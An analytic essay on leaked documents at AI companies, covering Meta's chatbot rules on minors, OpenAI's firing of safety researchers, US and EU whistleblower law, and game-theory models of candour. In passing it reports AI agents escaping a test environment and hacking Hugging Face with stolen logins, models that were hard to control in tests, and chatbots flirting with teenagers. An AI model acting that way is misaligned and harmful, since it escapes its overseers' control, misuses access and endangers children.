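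Meta removed the passages on flirting and romantic role play with children after Reuters sent it questions in early August, before the rules became public. Senator Edward Markey wrote to the company that it had not revised the rules until the Reuters report made them public. His timing is slightly off, but his main point holds, because Meta acted only when it knew that a reporter had the text.

Stone said Meta had not revised the other passages Reuters had flagged, and the company had no comment on the examples about race and the royal family.

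### The inquiries that followed

Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on crime, opened an investigation the day after the story. He asked Meta for every draft of the rules and for the names of the people responsible. Markey, who had written to Mark Zuckerberg about Meta's chatbots in September 2023, raised the subject again after the leak. He concluded that Meta "fundamentally has no regard for child safety", and cited a survey by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, in which 72% of teenagers had used AI companions at least once. On 25 August, 44 state attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies, warning that they would hold the companies responsible for knowingly harming children.

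At the end of August Meta said it was training its chatbots not to have romantic conversations with teenagers or talk to them about self-harm, and that it would limit which AI characters teenagers could use. The leak is the obvious explanation for these steps. In January 2026 Meta announced it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters altogether until it had a new version with parental controls. The leak probably mattered less to this decision, because Meta was about to face a jury in New Mexico over the safety of children on its platforms.

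New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, about 20 months before Reuters reported the leak, and most of its case concerned Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 the jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. On 6 August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered the company to put another $567 million into a fund to repair the harm, and to change how its products treat minors.

The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) requires Meta to prevent users under 18 in the state from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots. Meta must also stop adults from using the chatbots to simulate such interactions with a minor. These requirements are close to what Stone had said was Meta's policy all along, but a court can now enforce them, and Meta must report on its compliance twice a year.

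Biedscheid's passages on chatbots rely on Meta's own arguments and on an expert's testimony about how adults and adolescents can misuse the chatbots. They do not cite the leaked rules. Meta had spent much of the trial explaining that teenagers get around its safety tools, yet Biedscheid wrote that it expressed "exasperated surprise" that people did not use the chatbots as instructed. He held that Meta should have expected misuse. The leak may have encouraged the state to ask for a chatbot rule, but the judge had enough reason to impose one without the leak.

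The state had unreleased Meta documents about what the company knew of the wider harms. PPC Land listed several, including a 2019 test in which 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. Reporters had one important document about chatbots, while the state's lawyers could use years of records about the platforms.

The order covers only children in New Mexico (Education Week, 2026). Its obligations last five years, not counting time under appeal if Meta posts a bond. Meta told reporters that it disagreed with the ruling and would appeal, according to Fox Business' *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections*.

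Most other states got less on chatbots. In late August Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over ten years to settle similar claims by more than 50 attorneys general, subject to court approval. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, said he had hoped the deal would include his state's direct ban on romantic and sexualised chatbot interactions with minors (Gioino, 2026, *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*). He still called the deal real progress, and had already begun drafting a state law on chatbots. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said on the day of the settlement that chatbots "pose a comparable concern" to social media (Whitford and Miller, 2026, *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*).

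### Why these leaks led to a remedy

Reporters at Vox and Reuters had complete documents. Before Vox published the exit papers, Altman could describe the problem as a provision about "potential equity cancellation". Afterwards, anyone could see the deadlines, the ban on criticism and the company's power to block sales. Reuters published only parts of Meta's rules, but Meta could not easily claim that the unpublished parts changed the meaning, because Reuters had seen them too.

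Each document also contained a specific rule. The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role play with teenagers, and Fast Company had reported that some of Meta's sexually suggestive chatbots resembled children. A company can blame reports like these on misbehaving users or failed filters, but not when its own manual lists the conduct as acceptable. Critics can also demand that a company delete a written rule, which is a more exact demand than fixing a poor safety culture.

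The approvals made it harder to blame a junior employee. The evidence was stronger at OpenAI, where four senior people had signed the papers. At Meta, Reuters identified only departments and a job title. That showed the rules were official, but Hawley still asked who was responsible.

Finally, both companies could act immediately while giving up little. OpenAI gave up a power that it said it had never used, and Meta removed some text. Neither needed a regulator's permission or a customer's consent. Anthropic's memo on Gulf investment was also detailed and came from the company's leadership, but acting on the criticism would have meant turning down billions of dollars, and Anthropic went ahead.

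These conditions were not enough for the passage about race. It was in the same document as the rule about children, had the same approvers, and was just as easy to delete, yet Meta left it alone when Reuters asked. The most likely reason is that Meta could not defend the rule about children to anyone and had publicly claimed to forbid what the rule allowed, whereas some people would defend letting a chatbot write an offensive argument on request, if only on grounds of free expression. So a leak is most likely to bring a quick remedy when nobody inside or outside the company will defend the rule. But this conclusion rests on two cases that stand out because something changed, and companies may have ignored many leaks of equally specific documents.

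Meta's remedy was quick but harder to check than OpenAI's. Former OpenAI employees could see whether the company had released them and, if it had, could criticise it openly. Meta removed a passage from its manual, but this did not show that its chatbots had stopped flirting with children, particularly as Stone had admitted that the company enforced its policies unevenly. Meta also declined to give Reuters the revised document.

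In *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*, Willison found Meta's decision to keep the rules confidential understandable but frustrating, because such documents are some of the best available descriptions of how an AI system should behave. OpenAI has published a similar document, the Model Spec, since May 2024, so publication is possible. Published rules may still go unenforced, but outsiders can test a chatbot against them without waiting for a leak.

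## OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026 and the rules on disclosure

Once a reporter has a document, a company can do little except respond to the story and look for the source. OpenAI looked for a source in September 2026, and by 1 October it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They deny being the source, and OpenAI has not publicly accused them of giving anything to a reporter.

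### The investigation

On 1 September The Information published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly improves performance but makes its reasoning harder for people to follow. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarised a Wall Street Journal report. Later that month its security staff called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on the encrypted messaging app Signal. OpenAI suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher, partly in self-deleting messages.

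That is a different accusation from leaking to the press. An employee can consult an outside expert without wanting anything to become public, and none of these reports says that Greenblatt gave The Information anything.

Korbak and Balesni talked to outsiders as part of their work. According to AP, OpenAI had revealed in July that a large group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen login details to hack Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The company asked METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Forlini (2026) explained in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* that Korbak was METR's technical contact and Balesni also worked on the investigation. Wang, a program manager on the safety team, had said in March that she wanted independent lawyers to examine OpenAI's Pentagon contract.

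The Journal broke the news of the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI told the paper that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The first version of the story named nobody, but the Journal soon added the names and credited anonymous sources, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The researchers say they did not tell the press, which would mean that someone else leaked the news.

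### The researchers' letter and OpenAI's replies

Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered on 8 October in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a public letter to the groups that oversee safety at OpenAI. They wrote that they were not the source of the Information article and did not know who was. They said they had no reason to leak it, because the leak undermined their efforts to get several companies to agree on limits to such designs. The argument is reasonable, because a rival that reads about a successful design may copy it. But a researcher who thought those private efforts were failing might have wanted public pressure.

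Each also gave a separate account. Korbak said on X that OpenAI had told him orally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. He said the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and a guard walked him out of the building. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni had been discussing the proposed limits with people at other organisations. According to the letter, board members and senior executives knew about this, and he checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

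Wang's case was about access to an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and that its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox mixed with her own. She said she opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI first replied with a memo to staff from a research leader, which it also gave to the news site TechCrunch. The leader praised the three researchers' work and denied that OpenAI had retaliated against them. "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," the leader wrote, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). On 9 October the company posted a statement on X accusing the three of a "significant breach of trust" and saying it could not do its work without a high degree of trust.

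The memo was an authorised disclosure, so it deserves about as much weight as the statement on X. A company is entitled to publish its own messages while forbidding staff to do so. But OpenAI could choose which message about the dismissals the public saw, and the three researchers did not have the same access to the company's files.

### What is agreed, disputed and undisclosed

Both sides agree that OpenAI fired all three researchers and that its stated reason was how they handled information. The two sides also agree, at least in principle, on what should happen next. The researchers asked OpenAI to bring outside safety auditors into the company, keep its models open to monitoring, and let staff talk freely with outside safety groups, and the internal memo endorsed all of these requests.

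OpenAI says the researchers "violated clear policies", but Korbak and colleagues say that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that policies for it "were being developed in real time". Both could be partly right, because a company can have a clear general rule against sharing secrets but no clear rule about what to tell an investigator it has invited in.

OpenAI has been inconsistent about whether the dismissals involved METR. It did not link them to METR when it spoke to Forlini, but a spokesperson told TechCrunch that the "pattern of misconduct" went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group. That implies such sharing was part of the case and makes Korbak's account of his dismissal more believable.

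The sharpest disagreement is about motive. AP reported that Balesni wrote on X that OpenAI fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". All three had posted in September about safety or about slowing AI development. But 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition calling for a slower pace, and others had donated to oppose the company's president in politics, apparently without losing their jobs, so speaking out is a poor explanation by itself. OpenAI might still have looked harder for faults in a few prominent critics than in everyone else. To judge that, an outsider would need to know how the company treated other employees who handled information the same way.

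OpenAI has not said what information it thinks the three mishandled, which policies they broke or who received the information. It is also not publicly known whether they unlocked their phones, or whether OpenAI found The Information's source. The letter does not mention Greenblatt or Signal, perhaps because the Journal's details about them came out later. It mentions a rumour that the researchers had shared a board-level memo, and complains that OpenAI never raised the rumour with them.

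Companies have good reasons to say little about a dismissal, including the risk of a defamation suit, so OpenAI's silence on the details does not show that its evidence is weak. But its accusation that three named people engaged in a "pattern of misconduct" damages their reputations and, without details, is almost impossible to rebut. An independent review of the evidence could resolve much of the doubt about the accusation without publishing any secrets, but Bot Mutiny found no report of one.

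### The dismissals of April 2024

OpenAI had fired researchers for alleged leaking before. In April 2024 The Information reported that the company had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning and had spent time on the safety team. OpenAI had investigated internally, according to Silicon UK, but nobody outside the company knew what they had allegedly leaked.

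That June, Aschenbrenner said he had shared a brainstorming document with three outside researchers for comment about six months before OpenAI fired him, and that he thought it contained nothing sensitive. He had also sent board members a memo warning that OpenAI was poorly protected against theft by foreign governments. He said the company told him he would have received only a warning if he had not sent this memo. In *OpenAI #8*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, concluded that if this was true, OpenAI had retaliated against a whistleblower. OpenAI later told The New York Times that Aschenbrenner's security concerns had not led to his departure.

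In both that year and 2026, OpenAI dismissed safety researchers after they had contact with outside experts. Both times, the researchers said the contact was normal, and the company denied punishing them for their warnings. This makes it harder to treat the 2026 case as a misunderstanding about one unusual investigation, but it may only mean that safety researchers talk to outsiders more than other staff do and so have more chances to break the rules.

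In 2026, the three researchers answered with a joint letter within about a week, while Aschenbrenner had taken about two months to tell his story. OpenAI's withdrawal of its non-disparagement terms in May 2024 probably helped them respond faster.

### How companies try to control disclosure

Almost everyone who joins an AI company signs a confidentiality agreement. The company can sue a person who breaks it, but companies rarely want to, because the employee's lawyers could use discovery to demand company documents. Dismissal is quicker and requires no judge. Most US employees work "at will", which means an employer may dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. OpenAI therefore did not have to prove that the three researchers had done something wrong.

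Companies also limit who can see a document. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI staff working on one secret model had to check that colleagues belonged to the project before discussing it with them in the office. Such restrictions protect a technical design well because few people need to know it, but they are useless for a memo meant to persuade the whole staff. An executive can instead speak at a meeting and put nothing in writing, but Altman's remarks to OpenAI's staff about the Pentagon leaked from meetings.

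Access logs, which record who opened or copied a file, have the same weakness. A log gives an investigator a short list if twelve people opened a document before it leaked, but it is of little use if more than 2,000 people received the document on Slack, as with Amodei's Pentagon memo. Logs also don't record intent. In Wang's case, a log would presumably show that she opened an executive's email, which she admits, but not whether she did so by accident.

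A company can get around this by giving each reader a slightly different copy. Elon Musk has said that he once caught a leaker at Tesla by sending emails that looked identical but had either one or two spaces between sentences. Each gap carries one binary digit, so 13 gaps allow 2<sup>13</sup>, or 8,192, versions, more than enough for OpenAI's 4,500 employees. The trick fails if the leaker retypes the message or the reporter paraphrases it.

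If investigators find nothing in the company's own records, they may turn to employees' phones. California generally forbids employers to ask for employees' personal messages, but makes an exception for messages that the employer reasonably believes are relevant to an investigation of misconduct. The request to see the researchers' Signal chats may well fall within that exception. Employees can refuse, though few would feel free to when their employer can dismiss them at will. Searching one person's chats also exposes everyone who wrote to that person, possibly including a lawyer or a journalist. If the messages were deleted automatically, an innocent employee no longer has the best evidence to clear their name.

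The last tool is an internal hotline or similar channel for staff to report concerns, sometimes anonymously. It is the only one of these measures that gives employees less reason to go outside the company. It works only if they think that someone will act on their reports and that nobody will punish them for reporting. The dismissals will have made that harder to believe at OpenAI, whatever the real reason for them.

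Companies hope that an occasional dismissal will deter other leakers. In February 2025 Meta announced that it had fired about 20 employees for leaking and expected to fire more. Six months later Reuters obtained the company's 200-page rules for chatbots. Similarly, Vox obtained OpenAI's exit agreements about a month after the company's dismissals in April 2024. The dismissals might have prevented some leaks, but they clearly did not stop people from sharing the documents that mattered most.

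For years Anthropic seems to have relied more on its staff's shared sense of purpose, and its memos rarely leaked. In August 2026 Axios reported, based on one source, that Amodei worried that new employees were joining for the money and not the mission. The headline of Landymore (2026), *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats*, made a much harsher claim, but the article contained no evidence that Amodei had called anyone untrustworthy.

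Amodei's worry about his staff became public because somebody told a reporter about it. Staff who came for the money would not necessarily leak more. Someone with valuable shares has a strong reason to keep quiet, while someone who joined to make AI safe may feel obliged to speak if the company seems to be abandoning that goal. Amodei should perhaps worry more about the people who joined for safety, though they are also the people he most wants to hire.

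### What the law protects

Congressman Greg Casar reacted to the first reports by writing that OpenAI appeared to be "firing whistleblowers", but the fired researchers were probably not whistleblowers in the legal sense. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), explained that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or report a problem inside their company, but not those who go to private organisations or the press. Bullock added that disclosures to outside safety groups probably should not be legally protected, but that OpenAI might still have been wrong to fire the researchers.

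Whistleblower protection in the US depends on what an employee reports and to whom. The table lists the main laws that could apply to employees of AI companies.

| Law | What the report must concern | Who may receive it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SEC whistleblower rules | Possible violations of securities law | The SEC |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Fraud and securities violations at listed companies | Federal agencies, Congress, supervisors |
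| National Labor Relations Act | Pay and working conditions, raised together with colleagues | Colleagues, unions, government agencies, sometimes the press |
| Federal law on defence contractors | Lawbreaking, gross waste, abuse of authority or public danger connected with a Pentagon contract | Congress, inspectors general, contract officials, company investigators |
| California's general whistleblower law | Suspected violations of any law | Government agencies, managers, colleagues who can investigate |
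| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic danger from AI, or violations of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues who can investigate |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | AI-related lawbreaking, weak security against theft, serious public danger | Regulators, Congress, supervisors |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Breaches of certain EU laws, including the AI Act | Company channels, public authorities, in some cases the public |

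The SEC's rules are the most generous to people who use them. They forbid companies to obstruct reports to the commission, and a person whose information leads to penalties of more than $1 million can receive between 10% and 30% of the money. But the same law protects people from retaliation only if they reported to the SEC, as the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018). The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects people who report to a supervisor or to Congress, and it has covered Anthropic's staff since the company listed its shares in November.

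Neither law protects a person who goes to a newspaper. Two auditors at Boeing told a Seattle reporter about weaknesses in the company's financial controls, and Boeing fired them. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the Ninth Circuit ruled that Sarbanes-Oxley did not protect disclosures to the media. That court's decisions bind federal judges in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

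Labour law is the main exception. Under the National Labor Relations Act, most employees below the level of supervisor may act together over pay and working conditions, which can include talking to a reporter. The right does not cover every criticism of an employer. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking their station's programmes, because the leaflets did not mention the pay dispute behind them. A group of employees who told a reporter that OpenAI punished people for raising concerns would have a fair claim to protection, but their claim would be weaker, as in the technicians' case, if they said only that its models were dangerous to the public.

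SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, took effect in January 2026. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's safety rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. A catastrophe is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

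SB 53 probably covered the jobs that Korbak, Balesni and Wang held. But it protects disclosures only to listed recipients, which include California's attorney general but not METR or Greenblatt. The attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in the week of the dismissals, as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving its models. If the researchers had taken evidence of catastrophic danger to him, OpenAI could not lawfully have fired them for it.

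The dismissed employees might have a better argument based on what they said inside the company, where, according to the Journal, they campaigned to keep AI systems open to outside scrutiny. If they could show that they had warned managers of a specific danger and that the warning contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. A general call for slower development would probably not be specific enough.

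The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, would fill some of the gaps. It would cover every employee and contractor working on AI, and the dangers they report could be smaller than SB 53 requires. It would also protect warnings that a company's technology is easy to steal, which was the subject of Aschenbrenner's memo to the board. Reports to the press or to an outside safety group would remain unprotected.

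The EU Whistleblower Directive goes further, protecting people who make information public if they have already reported it to the authorities and no appropriate action followed, usually within three months. It also protects people who go public at once if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger, or that the authorities would retaliate or do nothing. Since August 2026 these rules have covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. An engineer in Dublin could therefore sometimes be protected for giving a newspaper evidence that a colleague in San Francisco would be fired for sharing.

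### A memo on government talks, given to a reporter

A California AI company could almost certainly fire an engineer who gave a reporter a memo like Amodei's, in which the chief executive describes the company's talks with the Pentagon. None of the US laws in the table would be likely to protect the engineer.

The securities laws and the law on defence contractors do not protect disclosures to reporters. Neither does SB 53, which also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, and the Pentagon would say that everything it wanted was lawful. Most engineers would not hold the kind of job that SB 53 covers. Under labour law, the engineer could argue that the memo concerned working conditions, because a military contract determines what staff have to build. That argument would be stronger if colleagues were already organising against the contract. But an engineer who acted alone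 and leaked a memo about contract terms would probably lose.

European law would give an employee in Dublin little help. The directive protects reports of breaches of EU law, but the AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes. The European Court of Human Rights has been more sympathetic to leakers. In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), it ruled for an employee of the accounting firm PwC who had given clients' tax documents to a journalist, because the public interest in the documents outweighed the harm to the firm. A memo about government surveillance might pass a similar test. But that case concerned a criminal conviction, and a dismissed employee would first have to go through national courts.

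The reporter would be much safer than the engineer. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court held that a radio host could broadcast a recording on a matter of public concern even though someone else had made it illegally. So the newspaper can usually publish a memo that its source had no right to share. (The position is different if the memo contains classified information, because the source would then risk prison.)

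The engineer would be in a stronger position if they had given the memo to a member of Congress. The law on defence contractors covers evidence of abuse of authority and of lawbreaking in negotiating a Pentagon contract. Amodei's memo was mostly opinion and bargaining history, so much of it would not qualify. But Judge Lin later found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, and an employee who had sent Congress evidence of that could have had a serious claim to protection.

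This route is difficult to use when the disclosure concerns a negotiation with the government, because most of the protected recipients work for that same government, some of them at the Pentagon. Congress is more independent but slow, whereas the dispute over Anthropic's contract went from ultimatum to ban in three days. Employees have no protected way to tell the public about such talks while they are still going on.

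### Security, trust and safety work

OpenAI had good reasons to take leaks seriously in September. Its model designs are worth a great deal to competitors and foreign governments. Weeks before the dismissals, the authorities had arrested a Saudi engineer at OpenAI on suspicion of bugging a room where its executives met, according to Free Press Journal. A company facing possible espionage cannot let each researcher decide alone which technical details are safe to share. Sharing them with an outside expert is risky even when the researcher means well, because the expert's phone may be easier to hack than the company's servers.

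Leaks also make executives less willing to be honest with staff. If OpenAI's leaders expected a technical discussion to appear in The Information, they would invite fewer people and might leave out safety researchers.

However, outside evaluators depend heavily on help from a company's employees. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, only six days, and Nolan reported criticism that METR had too little time and access. With so little time, evaluators need employees who will answer questions quickly and tell them what else to ask about. An employee who fears dismissal will consult a lawyer first or give the shortest true answer. Wang wrote that anyone still at OpenAI who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups "could be next, without being told why".

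So far the evidence for such a chilling effect comes mostly from the three researchers, who said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They were in a position to hear from those colleagues, but they also had a reason to emphasise the harm. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had refused to sign the company's exit papers, had already told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on publishing research about AI risks.

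OpenAI could reduce the conflict by publishing rules on what employees may tell outside safety groups, as Korbak and colleagues asked. The rules could forbid staff from sharing details of model designs but let them discuss incidents and test results with named organisations. They would protect the company's secrets better than a vague norm does, because a researcher acting in good faith would know what not to share. OpenAI needs such rules more than most companies because on 12 September, while it was looking for the source of the leak, Altman promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. If he keeps that promise, staff will be talking to outsiders every day.

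Leaking a memo about a contract or a political donation may embarrass a company or weaken it in a negotiation, but it does not help anyone build a dangerous system, as leaking a model design could. Confidentiality agreements rarely distinguish between the two. A company that punished both kinds of leak equally would be using the strong case for protecting its technology to shield its executives from criticism.

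### Whether staff stopped talking

Employees of AI companies continued to speak to the press after the dismissals. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November, cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. Researchers and other employees said they feared executives would put profits before safety, and several described unreleased models that had been hard to control in internal tests.

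Mills's count of two dozen sources is weak evidence about whether disclosure fell. She did not report how many of them worked at OpenAI, how many were outside both companies, or how many would have spoken to her before October. She might have found more or fewer in the summer. There was also more to talk about by November, including an unreleased Anthropic model's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so stories could have kept appearing at the same rate even if people had become more reluctant to speak.

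The dismissals may even have pushed some staff towards the press. OpenAI knew that Korbak was talking to METR because it had given him that job, but it may never have found out who talked to The Information. An employee might reasonably conclude that tipping off a reporter anonymously is safer than working openly with an outside evaluator. Counting news stories would not show whether employees had pulled back from evaluators, because reporters would have no story to write when someone stopped returning METR's calls.

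## How leaks affect bargaining and trust: research findings and the cases compared

In most of these cases, an executive wrote something for one group of people and another group read it. Economists and political scientists have modelled how a second audience affects a speaker's honesty and a negotiation. Psychologists have tested in experiments how an accused person can win back trust. None of this research is about AI companies and little of it is about leaks, so its conclusions need some adjusting before they apply to a memo on Slack.

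### One message, two audiences

In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) asked when people should believe someone who speaks to two audiences at once. Much of what an executive tells staff about a negotiation is "cheap talk", meaning claims that the speaker can make without giving anything up, that nobody can verify and that are not binding.

In the model, a sender knows which of two situations is true, and two receivers don't. Each receiver chooses between two actions and does best if her choice matches the truth. The sender's payoff is the sum of what he gets from each receiver's action. Let v<sub>1</sub> be what he gains in situation 1 if the first receiver believes the truth instead of the opposite, and v<sub>2</sub> the same gain in situation 2. Let w<sub>1</sub> and w<sub>2</sub> be the corresponding gains from the second receiver. A negative value means that he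 would rather deceive that receiver in that situation.

When the sender speaks privately to the first receiver, that receiver can believe him if neither v<sub>1</sub> nor v<sub>2</sub> is negative. If both receivers hear the same message, he is honest if neither v<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>1</sub> nor v<sub>2</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> is negative.

Suppose an executive tells staff whether the company will hold to a red line in talks with a government department.

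| True situation | Gain if staff believe the truth (v) | Gain if the department believes the truth (w) | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The company will refuse to give way | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 2. The company would give way if pressed | 2 | −5 | −3 |

Both staff numbers are positive because employees who discover that an executive misled them may leave. The department's numbers differ in sign because a company that would give way wants to hide it. Staff can believe whatever the executive tells them in private. If the department is listening too, an executive whose company would give way does better by claiming it would hold firm. Neither audience then learns anything from a claim of firmness. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion, and they suggest that if every statement in a treaty negotiation were public, only "vacuous posturing" might remain.

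A second audience can also make people more honest. If hiding its weakness from the department were worth only 1 to the company, the sum in situation 2 would be +1, and the executive would tell both audiences the truth. The department could then believe a statement it would have ignored in a private meeting, because the executive would lose more by lying to staff than they would gain by lying to the department.

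The original model covers only messages that are certain to be private or certain to be public, but it is easy to extend to a memo that might leak. If the department sees the memo with probability p, the executive stays honest in situation 2 as long as v<sub>2</sub> + p × w<sub>2</sub> is not negative. Here that means 2 − 5p ≥ 0, so p can be at most 40%. Staff, and the department if it gets a copy, can rely on the memo up to that level but not above it.

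Readers have more reason to trust a memo if its author expected it to stay private. Amodei's messages had almost never leaked, so the Pentagon had fairly good reason to read his memo as sincere. Altman's two previous messages about the Pentagon had reached reporters within about a day, so by the time he wrote to staff on 2 March, everyone, including his own employees, had more reason to discount what he wrote.

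Farrell and Gibbons also found that a sender sometimes does best by revealing nothing. In their example, a boss has two candidates for one promotion, and both may stay at the firm as long as neither knows who will get it. OpenAI may have been in a similar position over the super PAC Leading the Future. While the company's connection to the group was vague, politicians could treat the group as OpenAI's voice and staff could believe that it wasn't. The vagueness stopped working when staff wanted a statement they could show to congressional offices.

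The main objection to the model is its simplicity. It leaves out reputation, although an executive who lies to staff has to keep communicating with them afterwards. Its result that honesty in both private relationships guarantees honesty in public also depends on there being only two possible situations. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, allowed three types of sender and found cases in which talk is credible in private but not in public. The basic idea has some experimental support. In the laboratory study *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov found that adding a second audience changed what senders told the first.

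### How many readers a frank memo can have

Frankness gets harder as a company grows because a memo with more readers is more likely to leak. Let b be the benefit of writing candidly, such as employees who stay because they understand a decision. Let c be the harm if the memo leaks, and p the probability that it does. The executive should write candidly if b is greater than p × c.

If each of n readers leaks independently with probability 0.0001, the chance of at least one leak is p = 1 − 0.9999<sup>n</sup>. The table uses b = 2 and c = 20, in arbitrary units.

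| Readers | Chance of a leak | Expected cost (p × c) | Worth being candid? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.1 | Yes |
| 1,050 | 10% | 2.0 | Barely |
| 2,000 | 18% | 3.6 | No |
| 4,500 | 36% | 7.2 | No |

The last two rows are roughly the sizes of Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. Amodei's habit of thinking aloud on Slack made sense when Anthropic was a small research group, but by this calculation it stopped making sense at around a thousand employees, even if nearly all of them were completely discreet.

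The assumption of independence is wrong, however, because everyone reads the same memo. A memo that makes one employee angry enough to call a reporter has probably angered others. Suppose that one memo in ten is divisive, that each reader leaks a divisive memo with probability 0.001, and that nobody leaks the rest. The average probability that a reader leaks a memo is the same as before. But with 2,000 readers, about 86% of the divisive memos leak, which is fewer than 9% of all memos and about half the rate in the simple version.

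A long record of discretion is therefore a poor guide to whether a memo about a fight with the President will leak. An executive who estimated p from Anthropic's history would have put it far too low. With these numbers, candour in a divisive memo stops being worthwhile at about 105 readers.

A longer distribution list makes each reader more likely to leak, because the source is harder to find. It may also have a small opposite effect, since each reader can wait for someone else to leak the memo.

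None of this arithmetic applies to discovery. Brockman's journal had one intended reader, and it still came out.

The benefits and risks of a frank explanation to staff also vary. Both are greatest when the company has just done something alarming, because that is when staff most need the explanation and outsiders most want to read it. An executive facing a staff revolt might reasonably accept a leak if the explanation keeps people from leaving.

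### Negotiating in front of an audience

A leak can also affect a negotiation by giving one side's supporters something to hold it to. Fearon (1994), *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, models a crisis between two states in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. A leader who backs down loses support at home, and this "audience cost" grows as the public confrontation goes on. A leader who keeps escalating anyway shows the opponent that the threat is serious.

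In the model, the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down. Military strength and interests that both sides could see beforehand have no direct effect once the crisis has begun. Both leaders may commit themselves before either learns which of them is more determined, in which case they fight.

That is a fair description of Anthropic and the Pentagon at the end of February. Hegseth had set a public deadline and Amodei had publicly refused it. Both men had done this before the memo existed, so backing down was already difficult, and the leak can only have made it more so. In Fearon's model, a public threat is convincing because the leader chose to take the risk of making it. Amodei didn't choose to publish the memo, so although the leak may have made it harder for him to back down, it didn't show that he was willing to take that risk.

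The main objection is that audiences may not punish inconsistency much. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in crises since 1945, including Suez and the Cuban missile crisis, and found hardly any. Leaders kept their threats vague so that they could retreat. The public cared more about the policy than about whether the leader had kept his word, and no public that opposed the use of force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War*, describe ongoing debates over whether audience costs exist and how anyone would know.

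OpenAI's Pentagon deal fits the objection better than the theory. Altman told staff that he shared Anthropic's red lines, then accepted "all lawful purposes" soon afterwards. People complained about this apparent reversal, but the complaint that changed the contract was about surveillance with purchased data. As Snyder and Borghard would expect, Altman had also described his limits loosely enough to fit several different contracts.

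*The Politics of Blame* (Groseclose and McCarty, 2000) explains how talks can fail even when each negotiator knows exactly what the other would accept. In its model, Congress sends the president a bill to sign or veto while voters, who don't know his views, try to work them out. The president wants to look moderate, but Congress wants him to look extreme. Congress therefore sometimes sends a bill it knows he will veto, even though both would prefer an available compromise to the existing law.

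The theory predicts that vetoes make presidents less popular. In data from 1956 to 1992, the veto of a major bill lowered the president's approval by about two percentage points. This supports the theory but doesn't prove it, since voters may simply dislike seeing a president block bills. If voters learn that Congress meant to provoke the veto, they may blame Congress instead.

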